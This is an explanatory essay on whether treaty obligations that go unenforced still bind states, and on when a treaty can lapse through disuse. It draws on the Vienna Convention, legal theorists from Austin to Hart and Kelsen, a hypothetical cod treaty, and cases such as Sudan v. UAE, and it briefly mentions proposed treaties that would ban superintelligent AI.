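# Do unenforced treaty obligations still bind states? The legal rules, the record of the UN Charter and the Genocide Convention, and proposed treaties on advanced AI

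## What is a treaty obligation, and what does it mean for one to go unenforced?

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. States use treaties to settle borders, open markets, ban weapons and set up organisations such as the United Nations, and by joining one they take on duties towards the other members. No world police force makes them perform those duties. A duty can go unenforced because a state breaks it without consequences, or because no government invokes it for decades. Under the ordinary rules, the duty still binds until the treaty ends in one of the ways the law recognises. It is harder to say whether disuse can be one of those ways, and whether binding force is worth much without enforcement.

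The question matters now because several draft treaties would ban the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The obvious objection is that nobody could make a great power comply. People who raise it may mean that such a treaty would not bind states, or that it would bind them but they would break it anyway, and these two objections need different answers.

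### How a state becomes bound

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969; "the Vienna Convention"). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called, so a charter, a covenant or an exchange of letters can qualify. Even a solemn communiqué of shared principles usually does not qualify, because the governments that sign it do not intend to take on legal duties. Spoken agreements fall outside the Convention but can still be binding. Aust (2006), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)*, gives the example of a dispute over a bridge that Denmark was building across the Great Belt strait. Finland had taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In 1992 the two prime ministers settled it by telephone, agreeing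 that Finland would drop the case and Denmark would pay.

Many states, including the United States, have never joined the Vienna Convention. According to Aust, governments and courts rely on its rules even when the states concerned are not parties. They assume, usually without saying so, that the rules match customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. In a 1999 case between Botswana and Namibia, neither of which had joined the Convention, the ICJ used the Convention's rules to interpret an 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany.

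A state takes on a treaty's duties only by consenting to them. Signature is sometimes enough, but more often a government signs first and later ratifies, formally accepting the treaty as binding towards the other states. A state that did not sign may be able to accede later instead. Between signature and ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it only once it enters into force, on the date or condition the negotiators set. The Vienna Convention required 35 ratifications and did not take effect until January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. A state may join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a provision or accepts it only in modified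 form, if the treaty allows this and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. States outside the treaty have no duties under it unless they agree to them.

### What *pacta sunt servanda* requires

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention sets out the rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Every treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. The article does not make this duty depend on a court, a sanction or a complaint. A party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Under Article 42, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, only through the treaty's own terms or on grounds in the Convention, such as the consent of all the parties.

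The requirement of good faith is meant to stop a state from following a treaty's wording while defeating its purpose. *1969 Vienna Convention* (Salmon 2011), a commentary on Article 26, collects the case law. In 1910 an arbitral tribunal held that Britain could regulate the fishing that a treaty allowed Americans in Canadian waters, but only through regulations that were made in good faith and did not violate the treaty. In 1997 the ICJ went further and held that a treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions in making it should prevail over its literal application.

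Salmon sets out four conditions for the rule. The treaty must be in force, it must be valid, the states concerned must be parties to it, and the provision must be operative in the particular case. A provision can fail the last condition even while the treaty is in force. Some older treaties on warfare, for example, applied only if every state in the war was a party, so their duties did not apply if even one belligerent had not joined.

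Governments that want to escape a treaty seldom dispute the rule that treaties are binding, and instead argue that one of the rule's conditions has failed. When Russia repudiated the limits that the Treaty of Paris of 1856 had placed on it in the Black Sea, it cited other parties' violations and changed circumstances. The other powers protested, and in 1871 all of them, Russia included, signed a protocol affirming that no power can free itself from a treaty without the others' consent. Salmon takes such episodes as proof that states accept the rule. They are good evidence of what governments feel obliged to argue, but weaker evidence that the rule restrains them, because Russia got most of what it wanted.

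### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls a treaty duty "dead" or "toothless" may mean that it is not in force for the state in question, that the state has broken it, that no court has jurisdiction over the breach, or that no one will penalize the state for it. Whether one of these claims is true depends surprisingly little on whether the others are.

Suppose that two states, Alba and Corvia, ratify a treaty that limits each of them to 10,000 tonnes of cod a year. The treaty has a compromissory clause, which gives a court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty, but Corvia ratified with a reservation to that clause. Corvia's fleet then lands 14,000 tonnes. Corvia has breached a limit that binds it, but no court can hear the case. Alba buys much of its electricity from Corvia and decides to keep quiet, so Corvia faces no other consequences. If Corvia had instead signed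 the treaty without ratifying it, the catch limit would not bind it, and landing 14,000 tonnes would not be a breach. Alba might still close its ports to Corvian trawlers in anger, and Corvia would then be penalised for a catch it had every right to land.

In 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that it had no jurisdiction over a real dispute of this kind. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates (UAE) of breaching the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty whose parties undertake to prevent and punish genocide, by supporting a militia that was attacking the Masalit people of West Darfur. Both states are parties, but the UAE had joined in 2005 with a reservation to Article IX, the compromissory clause, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under the Convention. Sudan had never objected to the reservation. In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the Court held that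 the reservation removed its jurisdiction but did not change the duties concerning genocide itself. It struck the case from its list by nine votes to seven. The Court's press release, *The Court rejects Sudan’s Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025), repeats the principle that states must comply with the Convention, and answer for breaches of it, whether or not they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court did not decide whether the UAE had breached the Convention.

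The Court was applying a rule about as firm as any in international law. In its judgment between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice (2007) had held that obligations which no court is competent to judge "retain their validity and legal force". *Declaration of Judge Elaraby* quotes a 2002 order that makes much the same point. Sudan obtained nothing from the Court beyond a statement of this rule.

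### Who can make a state pay

Protest is the easiest response to a breach, and it has a legal use as well as a moral one. Under Article 45 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the main text on breach, an injured state can lose its claim through acquiescence, meaning silence or inaction that the law treats as consent. A protest guards against that. The articles, written by the UN's expert body for codifying international law, are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. A protest may achieve nothing else. Britain protested in 1908 when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, which a treaty allowed it only to administer, but the annexation stood.

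An injured state can go further and take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they did not respond to an earlier wrong, such as suspending a trade concession it owes the wrongdoer. The Commission's articles strictly limit this power. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and, unless the matter is urgent, give notice and offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They must aim to bring about compliance and end once the other state complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Countermeasures can work between fairly powerful states. When France broke a 1946 agreement on air services, the United States responded with countermeasures, and an arbitral tribunal upheld them. A small state has the same legal right against a large one, but it has much less to withhold.

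A party can also suspend a treaty after a material breach, which is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Suspension temporarily removes a state's duty to perform, whereas a countermeasure excuses the state for not performing a duty that still applies. Suspension suits a trade agreement but works rather badly for a ban on something dangerous, because the remedy is to let the victim do the dangerous thing too.

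Courts can declare a breach and order reparation, but only against states that have consented to their jurisdiction, and often long after the breach. Bosnia obtained emergency orders from the International Court of Justice twice in 1993. In 2007, the Court found a breach that had taken place in July 1995. In an opinion accompanying that judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007), Judge Peter Tomka wrote that courts are "usually powerless to stop wars" and that the UN Security Council has primary responsibility for peace. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the measure.

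Courts in some countries enforce treaties, within limits set by national law. Those limits do not determine whether a treaty binds the state internationally, though some people have assumed that they do. In 1997 John Bolton, a former American official, told a committee of Congress that treaties in their international operation are "simply 'political,' and not legally binding". He relied largely on American cases about the effect of treaties inside the United States. Frederic Kirgis, a law professor, replied in *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, a note for the American Society of International Law. He wrote that Congress can override a treaty at home, and American courts will then follow Congress, but the United States will still be in breach towards its treaty partners unless treaty law excuses it.

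Some treaties also set up monitoring bodies. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under the main human rights treaties, committees of experts review states' reports. Most monitoring bodies cannot punish anyone, but they are useful because they establish whether a breach has happened. Without them, other states would have to guess whether there was a breach to protest or answer with countermeasures.

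Which states may use these means depends on whom the duty protects. In the cod example, Alba is the obvious state to complain about Corvia's breach. Other duties are *erga omnes partes*, owed to all parties to the treaty in a common interest, and under Article 48 of the Commission's articles any party may demand that a breach of them stop. The Commission left open whether a party that has not itself been injured may also take countermeasures. Under Article 42, if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others, every other party counts as injured and has the full set of remedies. Disarmament is the usual example, and a ban on ASI would probably also qualify.

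### Four kinds of unenforced duty

A duty can go unenforced for different reasons, because there are many means of enforcement and none is automatic. States may never invoke the duty, a state may break it without consequence, it may depend on bodies or procedures that were never set up, or all parties may have abandoned it. The legal position differs in each case.

A treaty duty that no state has ever invoked may have nothing wrong with it. The parties may all be complying, or the occasion may never have come up. The allies did not invoke the promise of mutual defence in Article 5 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty until September 2001. But governments may also know of breaches and prefer not to mention them, and it is hard to tell from outside whether that is the reason no one has invoked a duty.

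A breach has legal consequences even when the state that committed it suffers no practical ones. Under the Commission's articles, that state must still perform the original duty, and it must also stop the breach and make full reparation. If the injured state stays silent for long enough, it may lose its claim over that breach, but the other state remains bound by the treaty. For example, if Alba says nothing about this year's cod, Corvia must still comply with the treaty next year.

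When a treaty provides for an institution or agreement that never came about, whether a duty already applies depends on whether the treaty makes that step a condition of the duty. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to supply the Security Council with armed forces through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. The duty to supply forces is in force but does not operate until there is an agreement, so a state that supplies no troops does not breach it, though it may have to negotiate in good faith. Other duties, such as the UAE's under the Genocide Convention, lack only an institution to police them and apply in full.

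Abandonment by all parties is the one case in which the duty may no longer exist. The parties to a treaty can always end it by agreement, but it is hard to tell whether years of shared neglect amount to such an agreement. The answer depends on evidence of what the governments intended, and agreement is much harder to show if even one party still protests at breaches or still performs its own side.

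## Does a rule need enforcement to count as law?

Most legal philosophers now accept that a rule can be law without enforcement, though they disagree about how widely it can be disregarded and still count as law. The question matters for treaties because the Vienna Convention sets out when a treaty binds a state, and a sceptic can ask why the Convention itself counts as law. If no one can make states keep their agreements, then the rule that they must keep them (*pacta sunt servanda*) is also unenforced, and it can hardly be what makes other treaty duties binding. Legal philosophers have argued over this objection for nearly two centuries.

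### Law as a command

The English jurist John Austin made the classic version of the objection in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). For Austin, laws in the proper sense are commands. A command expresses a wish and threatens harm (the sanction) to anyone who ignores it, and the commander must be able and willing to carry out the threat. A country's law consists of the commands of its sovereign, the person or body that most of the society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else. States have no sovereign above them, so Austin classed the rules between them as "positive morality", his term for rules that people set for one another without legal sanctions. He still thought that states had a reason to follow these rules, because nations fear provoking "general hostility" if they break them (quoted in Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting*, 2011).

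Austin's theory is little help in separating enforced treaties from unenforced ones. Suppose Alba had patrol boats and turned Corvia's trawlers back every year once they had landed their 10,000 tonnes of cod. The catch limit would still not be law in Austin's sense, because Alba is not Corvia's sovereign.

The theory also excludes much of what everyone accepts as domestic law. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, sets out the objections of Hart, the Oxford philosopher who did most to discredit it. Nobody commands customary law. The rules on making a will give people a power they may use and carry no threat. Statutes can bind the legislators who pass them, and they stay in force long after those legislators leave office. Constitutional law is especially hard to fit into the theory, because it limits the bodies that might count as sovereign.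 Austin accepted this and classed constitutional law, like international law, as positive morality. Few people who deny that treaties are law would say the same of the United States Constitution.

### Obligation without organised sanctions

Hart begins his own account in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), with a gunman who orders a victim to hand over a purse. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over, but not that the victim had a duty to. A threat can explain why someone acts without giving the person who makes it any right to the act, so a legal duty must be more than a threat.

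Some theorists had tried to keep the link between law and sanctions by treating a rule as a prediction that officials will punish whoever breaks it. Hart replied that this leaves out how the officials themselves use the rule. A judge who sentences a thief treats the law against theft as her reason for the sentence, not as a forecast of whether she will pass one. States use rules in the same way. When Alba complains that Corvia has landed 14,000 tonnes, it cites the limit as the reason for its complaint, which would make no sense if the limit were only a forecast that Alba would complain.

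Hart turned to international law in his last chapter. He granted that it has no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no centrally organised sanctions. In these respects it resembles the rules of a small society without a government, which impose duties but provide no official way to change the rules or settle disputes. He still concluded that it is law and not just morality (Lesser, 2014, *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*). His evidence was how governments behave. They press one another to conform, base claims on the rules and treat a breach as justifying reprisals. When they break a rule, they usually hide or dispute the facts rather than deny that the rule binds them.

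He also argued that organised sanctions matter more inside a country because individuals are roughly equal in strength. The law-abiding majority can therefore restrain a criminal fairly easily, and without that protection honest people would be at the mercy of the rest. States are so unequal that no system of sanctions could reliably restrain the strongest, and trying to might start a war worse than the original wrong. A reader could accept this argument and still find it a rather gloomy defence, because it explains why there is no world police force but offers no substitute.

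Payandeh objects that Hart made international law look more primitive than it is by comparing it mainly with criminal and private law. Constitutional law is a fairer comparison, because it also governs those who hold power.

For Hart, a rule with no higher rule behind it exists only if the people it governs accept it as a standard. For treaties, the rule that needs this acceptance is the general rule that agreements are binding. A particular treaty can be valid because states made it in the accepted way, even if they have neglected it since. A neglected treaty would therefore stop being valid only if states stopped accepting the general rule, or if they also accepted a rule that neglect ends treaties.

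### When disuse destroys a rule

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, was closer to Austin in tying law to force. He described law as the "organization of force", a phrase Hathaway and Shapiro quote, and saw a legal rule as an instruction to apply a sanction when someone behaves in a certain way. But he did not think law required a sovereign. In his view, states enforce international law themselves through reprisals and war, much as families in early societies punished wrongs through feuds. He therefore considered international law to be law, though of a primitive sort.

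Kelsen distinguished a rule's validity, its existence as a binding rule, from its effectiveness, which depends on whether people obey it or officials apply it. In his view, a legal system's rules are valid only if the system as a whole is broadly effective. Within such a system, a single rule remains valid when someone breaks it, because otherwise there would be no violation to punish. But in the second edition of his *Pure Theory of Law* (1960), he held that a rule loses its validity if it remains permanently ineffective. He treated this loss, called desuetude, as a negative kind of custom, in which long disregard of a rule creates a new customary rule that abolishes the old one.

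Kelsen's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A duty that no one has ever enforced is still effective if the parties comply with it. It also remains effective when one powerful state ignores it, as long as others observe it or respond to the breach. Under Kelsen's theory, an individual treaty duty can in principle cease to be law, but whether the law of treaties allows this is a separate question.

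### Law that nobody expects to enforce

Richard Baxter, an American judge on the International Court of Justice, thought international lawyers had largely settled this question. In *International Law in Her Infinite Variety*, Baxter (1980) starts from the premise that international rules create obligations "even though they may not be enforced by sanctions". He then makes the more radical argument that some norms, which he called "soft" law, can be part of the law without creating enforceable rights or duties at all.

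Baxter's best example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Western and Communist governments set out principles for their relations in Europe. Much of it reads like a treaty, with exact rules on giving notice of military manoeuvres. But near the end, the governments declared that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, which signalled that they did not mean it to bind them like one. Baxter argued that such texts still affect what governments can say later. A state that has agreed to a norm on family visits across borders can no longer insist that such visits are purely its own affair.

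Baxter thought that some true treaties create real but fragile obligations. For example, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Nobody expected a court to enforce the treaty. According to Baxter, the parties complied because a violation might lead the others to withdraw and the treaty to collapse.

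Baxter goes too far when he says that a complaint that a state has not negotiated in good faith is "mere rhetoric" unless some body can judge whether it has. That treats the lack of a judge as the lack of a duty, and the International Court of Justice has since firmly distinguished the two. His broader point is sound, though. Before asking whether neglect has weakened a duty, one has to check how much of a duty the governments wrote down.

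### Enforcement by exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro, two professors at Yale, are inclined to think that law can exist without enforcement. They mention the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a society of angels with a legislature and courts but no need for punishment. Since many people do not trust their intuitions about angels, Hathaway and Shapiro grant for the sake of argument that most rules in a legal system must have some enforcement behind them, but they deny that enforcement has to mean officials using physical force.

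Medieval Iceland is one of Hathaway and Shapiro's counterexamples. For more than three centuries it had courts and a national assembly that made laws, but no police. The courts could make a wrongdoer an outlaw, and private people had to carry out the judgment. The medieval Church also had courts, and enforced their decisions by excommunication. Hathaway and Shapiro call the non-violent method "outcasting", which means denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. International law mostly leaves outcasting to states.

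The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how states can enforce a treaty by withdrawing a benefit. Suspending the limits in response to a breach would only lead to more of these chemicals, so the Protocol uses trade instead. Members may trade the listed chemicals with one another but must refuse to trade them with outsiders. If a member exceeds its limits, the others can suspend its trading rights.

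Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting requires benefits to withhold, and that it favours powerful states over weak ones. A state that needs little from the other members can tolerate exclusion, and members may never exclude a state they all depend on.

Their argument also shows that even the strict theory they are attacking requires enforcement only for most rules of a legal system. The theory also requires only that a means of enforcement exists, whether or not anyone obeys because of it. Someone could therefore hold that law needs sanctions and still accept that a particular treaty duty is law, even if no state has ever imposed sanctions for breaching it.

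### The realist reply

A realist can accept everything so far and still say that it does not matter. According to Payandeh's summary, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that a state's interests decide whether it complies with its obligations. They do not dispute that international law exists, but they deny that states obey it out of respect for law.

They explain apparent obedience in four ways, which the cod treaty can illustrate. Corvia may stay under 10,000 tonnes because its fleet cannot catch any more, in which case the treaty changes nothing. It may fear that if it overfishes this year, Alba will overfish next year and both will lose the stock. Alba may be strong enough to threaten it. Or the two states may need a common arrangement, such as a line between their fishing grounds, and neither gains by departing from it once it is settled.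 In all four cases, Corvia could comply without caring that the limit is legally binding.

This realist theory is about why states act, and it does not show that they have no legal duty. Many people pay their taxes only because they fear a fine, but the tax code is still law. Treaties can be useful even if the theory is right. A written limit defines what counts as cheating for both governments, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain even between purely selfish states, and the Montreal Protocol's threat of lost trade appeals entirely to self-interest. Realists deny that legal obligation gives states an additional motive to comply. Whether realists are right depends on evidence about what states do, not on how we define law.

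### The statute that the police ignore

The most direct argument that an unenforced rule is still law is a comparison with domestic law. Weisburd (1996), in *The Effect of Treaties and Other Formal International Acts*, imagines an American state whose legislature bans several forms of gambling, while the police in some areas never enforce the ban. It would be odd to say that gambling had become legal in those areas, because the power to repeal the ban belongs to the legislature, not the police.

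Weisburd then argues that the comparison fails for customary international law, because the same states make the rules and enforce them. If they freely violate a supposed custom and no one reacts, it is hard to find any separate act of lawmaking that keeps the rule in force. He doubts, for example, that a government whose diplomats condemn torture while it regularly tortures some of its prisoners accepts a rule against torture in any meaningful sense. He concludes that a customary rule must be one that states either generally obey or face sanctions for breaking. He attributes his starting premise, that law works by coercing obedience, to Hart. That is a doubtful reading, since Hart did so much to separate obligation from threats. But Weisburd's argument that the same states make and enforce the rules does not depend on Hart.

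Treaties fall between the gambling statute and custom. They have a text and a formal act of consent, so no one has to infer their existence from how states behave. If ten of a treaty's 150 parties overlook a breach, they are much like the police, because they cannot repeal the treaty for everyone. The comparison fails when all the parties ignore the duty, because together they can repeal the treaty. This is the case when Alba and Corvia both exceed the catch limit for thirty years and neither objects.

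Only under Austin's theory can an unenforced treaty duty never be law, and the same is true of enforced ones. Under the other theories, a duty that governments accepted as binding can remain law despite repeated breaches, as long as states generally still treat treaties as law and some parties still perform the duty or object when others do not. These theories differ on a duty that every party disregards. Under Kelsen's, permanent disregard can end the duty, while under Hart's, whether it ends depends on whether states accept disuse as a way of ending a treaty.

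## Can a treaty end because nobody uses it?

Disuse can end a treaty, but on the orthodox view only when it shows that all the parties have agreed to abandon it. The Vienna Convention does not list disuse as a way of ending a treaty, but some scholars think that desuetude, or lapse through disuse, still operates as customary law outside the Convention. The disagreement seldom changes the result, because both sides look at the same evidence. That evidence can be very hard to interpret. Since November 2025, for example, China and Japan have been arguing over whether three clauses of the UN Charter, written against the losers of the Second World War, still have any force.

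### The ways out of a treaty

The Vienna Convention's grounds for ending a treaty are meant to be exhaustive, apart from any exits the treaty itself provides. The International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, explained this in a 1966 commentary on what became Article 42.

Consent is the simplest ground for ending a treaty. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw, in the way the treaty provides. Either can also happen at any time if all the parties agree after consulting the other states that have consented to the treaty.

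Many treaties have no exit clause. Under Article 56, a party can leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, traces this rule to a disagreement between two of the Commission's rapporteurs, the members who prepared its drafts. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice assumed in 1957 that a treaty with no exit clause would normally last until all the parties agreed to end it. In 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock proposed instead that the right to leave depend on the treaty's subject. A state could leave a trade agreement or a military alliance, but a boundary, peace or disarmament treaty would continue indefinitely. Waldock's proposal divided the Commission, and Article 56 was the compromise.

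North Korea tested the article in 1997 by announcing that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that no party could leave, because the drafters had put exit clauses in comparable treaties of the period and had deliberately left them out of the Covenant. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, but for a different reason: Article 54 required the consent of every other party. As Helfer points out, a state that stops performing after a failed attempt to withdraw is still a party and may be in breach.

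Under Article 59, a later treaty can replace an earlier one if all the parties to the earlier treaty join it. They must also have intended the later treaty to govern the matter, or the two treaties must be so incompatible that states cannot apply both at the same time.

Article 60 lets the other parties respond to a material breach by suspending or ending the treaty, but the breach does not end it automatically. In the two-party cod example, Alba may do either. Where there are many parties, the others can end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, though some of them may be able to suspend it on their own. The article makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. A government whose captured soldiers are being tortured therefore cannot respond by suspending its own duty not to torture prisoners.

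A state can invoke impossibility under Article 61 only if something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. The extinction of the cod would probably qualify, but Corvia could not rely on it if Corvia had caused it by fishing beyond the limit.

Governments are most tempted to invoke Article 62, on changed circumstances, so the drafters set strict conditions for its use. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen. It must affect circumstances that were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke the article against a boundary treaty or rely on a change caused by its own breach. Under Article 64, a treaty also ends if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot depart by agreement.

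If a ground for ending a treaty concerns only some of its clauses, those clauses can end while the rest stay in force. The clauses must be separable from the rest, and accepting them must not have been an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole.

None of this fits a treaty that the parties have forgotten. They can usually still perform it, and circumstances may have changed very little. Consent seems to be the only promising ground for ending it, if a state can consent without announcing it.

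### Notice and silence

A state cannot rely on a ground such as breach or changed circumstances just by ceasing to perform its obligations. Article 65 requires it to tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. It may go ahead if no party objects; otherwise, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

The drafters wanted to stop states from deciding for themselves whether their excuses for leaving a treaty were valid. Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, proposed a presumption that every properly concluded treaty binds its parties, so a state claiming otherwise would have to prove its case. Governments had often claimed a right to leave as a pretext for escaping inconvenient duties, and Waldock thought this had always made treaties less secure.

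A state can also lose grounds for ending a treaty by staying silent. Under Article 45, it can no longer rely on certain grounds, including breach and changed circumstances, if it learns the facts and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves in a way that amounts to acquiescence. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* bases this rule on good faith. The Commission was worried about a government that carries on after a breach, then brings it up years later when it wants to leave for different reasons. If Alba knowingly overlooks Corvia's extra 4,000 tonnes for a decade and then discovers a profitable export market for cod, it can no longer use the old breach to end the treaty. The rule applies only if the state was free to act on the facts it knew.

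Under Article 45, a victim's silence about a breach helps to keep the treaty in force.

### How the drafters dealt with disuse

The Commission knew about desuetude and chose not to give it an article. Its approach began with Fitzmaurice, who wrote in 1957 that if the parties neither apply nor invoke a treaty for long enough, one may be able to infer a tacit agreement to treat it as finished. The treaty would then end because of that agreement, not because of its age or disuse as such. Waldock's 1963 report had a section on the "duration, termination and obsolescence" of treaties but did not give obsolescence its own article.

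In 1966 the Commission considered whether to recognise "obsolescence" or "desuetude" as a distinct ground for ending a treaty, and decided against it. In its commentary, in the United Nations volume, the Commission explained that either may in fact cause a treaty to end, but that the legal basis is then "the consent of the parties to abandon the treaty", inferred from their conduct. It therefore thought that the article on consent, now Article 54, already covered such cases.

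On this view, desuetude is a kind of evidence. A lawyer who argues that a treaty has lapsed must show that the parties agreed to end it, and decades of disuse may help to prove that they did. Desuetude doesn't have to be added to the grounds listed in Article 42, because the treaty ends by agreement, which the list already covers.

Article 54 fits disuse a little awkwardly, because it calls for consultation with the other contracting states, and governments that let a treaty fall out of use do not consult each other about it. In *La désuétude en droit international public*, an unusually thorough study of the subject, Kolb (2007) notes that one earlier writer made this objection but still accepted the theory of tacit consent.

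The Commission also left open whether custom can override a treaty. Its 1964 draft had provided that a new rule of customary law could modify a treaty if the rule bound all the parties. The Commission dropped this provision in 1966 because it thought the effect would depend on the circumstances and on what the parties intended, and that the relation between custom and treaties was too complex to settle in passing. Scholars who see desuetude as a form of custom can therefore argue that the Commission did not rule it out.

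### Desuetude as a rule of its own

Kolb argues that governments rarely decide to abandon a treaty that falls out of use. Officials stop applying it, other governments do not complain, and after many years everyone behaves as though it were gone. A lawyer who calls this a tacit agreement is usually attributing to governments an intention they never formed. Kolb thinks this fiction survives because it supports the idea that only a state's own will can bind or release it. If agreement were what ended the treaty, the long disuse would be irrelevant, since states can agree to end a treaty without waiting years.

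Kolb prefers to describe desuetude as a negative custom, much as Kelsen did. It requires a long period in which the parties do not apply the rule and a gradually formed belief among them that it no longer holds. Kolb restricts the concept to treaties because a customary rule depends on practice and ends without it, so no special doctrine is needed. A treaty's text remains even when no one applies it, so something other than the lack of practice has to end the treaty. Kolb compares the process to ivy growing over the text until nobody can see it.

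Critics reply that governments' beliefs in such cases concern the fate of a single treaty and have little to do with general law, so "agreement" is the more natural word. Most writers side with the critics. Helfer remarks, without entering this debate, that in practice treaties also end by desuetude, although the Convention's list is supposed to be exhaustive.

Kolb concedes that the choice of theory makes almost no practical difference. Whether a judge looks for tacit consent or negative custom, the judge will ask how each government could reasonably have understood the others' conduct. The theories might lead to different results for a treaty with 190 parties, many of which have never said or done anything about the neglected clause. Custom requires a general practice that states accept as law, which may be easier to show than the consent of all 190.

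Clear examples are scarce under either theory. Kolb reviews incidents in state practice that an earlier scholar had collected as cases of desuetude and finds no clear example. In some, later treaties confirmed the supposedly dead rule, and in others the government that pleaded desuetude was pressing for a new treaty. Kolb finds only one court decision that unmistakably applies the doctrine, an Austrian judgment of 1973. Cases may be rare because the doctrine's conditions are strict, or because governments prefer to end unused treaties by express agreement.

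Sean Watts, a law professor at the United States Military Academy, thinks more treaty rules are candidates for having ended through disuse than lawyers admit. In the Lieber Institute's *Law of War Unmaking*, he lists rules of war that states have largely ignored. A 1907 convention requires neutral countries to intern troops from warring states who enter their territory. Few have ever done so, and even fewer have complained when others did not. The 1949 Geneva Conventions require warring states to appoint "protecting powers", neutral countries that supervise how each side treats the other's people, but states have reportedly used the system in only five conflicts.

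Watts considers the protecting powers one of the strongest cases for desuetude, but the example is weaker than that. Governments treated the system as available each of the five times they used it, and Watts accepts that it remains an option. The duty to appoint a protecting power may have lapsed, or it may still bind states that find it awkward and prefer not to raise it with one another.

### A working test

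Both theories lead to much the same test. A treaty duty has ended through disuse if occasions to perform it kept arising, the parties' governments neither performed nor invoked it, and their conduct makes sense only if they all believed the duty had ended. Whoever claims that a duty has ended this way must prove it.

No fixed number of years can serve as the test for when disuse ends a treaty. Kolb asks whether the limit should be fifty years, a hundred or a thousand, and answers that any figure would threaten old treaties that the parties want to keep, such as boundary agreements. The number of occasions to apply a rule matters more than the number of years it goes unused. Some treaty rules govern rare events, such as a warring state's seizure of neutral aircraft for its own use, and forty years without a case may mean only that no state needed the aircraft. If a duty comes up every week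 at an embassy or a port, disuse could provide convincing evidence much sooner that states have abandoned it.

Only the conduct of governments counts, so traders cannot end a treaty by ignoring it. A government gives evidence that it has abandoned a treaty when it refuses its own citizens' requests to insist on the treaty abroad. Not every party has to take an active part. When the Commission discussed how practice can modify a treaty, it accepted that some parties might have taken no part, as long as the practice established the agreement of the parties as a whole. Two parties to a larger treaty can also let it lapse only between themselves if its duties are owed between pairs of states, as in an extradition treaty. Disarmament duties do not work this way, because each party owes them to all the others at once.

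Good evidence that the parties share an intention to end a treaty includes official lists of treaties in force that omit it, later agreements that make sense only if it has ended, and open conduct inconsistent with it to which no one objects. For example, Switzerland had made treaties before the First World War that gave foreigners an almost unlimited right to settle. After the war the parties restricted immigration, and according to Kolb nobody protested. The Swiss government concluded that the parties had tacitly come to accept the restrictions, although lawyers have disagreed about whether to call this desuetude or reinterpretation. A protest, a renewed promise or continued performance by even one party is evidence against a shared intention to end the treaty. An unused exit clause is ambiguous, because the parties may have wanted to keep the treaty or may have thought it had already ended.

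Breach alone is not enough to show that a treaty has lapsed, because it is weak evidence of what a government believes. Watts observes that many violations of the laws of war come from negligence, or from a calculation that compliance would be worse for the state than breach. In neither case has the state decided that the rule has ended. Watts thinks it becomes reasonable to infer that states consider a rule ended when violations are deliberate, widespread and repeated, and the states with a right to complain do not condemn them.

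Silence doesn't prove much either, because a state can stay silent for many reasons. Alba may say nothing about Corvia's catch because it needs Corvia's electricity. In the early 1920s, Persia announced that it would again apply old treaty provisions restricting foreigners' right to buy land. The Italian envoy objected that foreigners had been buying land for years in the honest belief that the provisions had lapsed. Persia answered that it had failed to apply them only because of arbitrary pressure from Russia. Kolb notes that if this was true, nobody could fairly have taken Persia's inaction for consent.

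Suppose Alba and Corvia both exceed the cod limit for thirty years and neither complains. This is some evidence that they have abandoned the treaty, but each may simply be tolerating the other's cheating while it cheats. Abandonment becomes the best explanation if both governments also publish national quotas of 15,000 tonnes, stop exchanging the catch reports that the treaty requires, and drop the treaty from their official lists. A single serious protest from Alba in the twenty-ninth year would make that conclusion very hard to defend.

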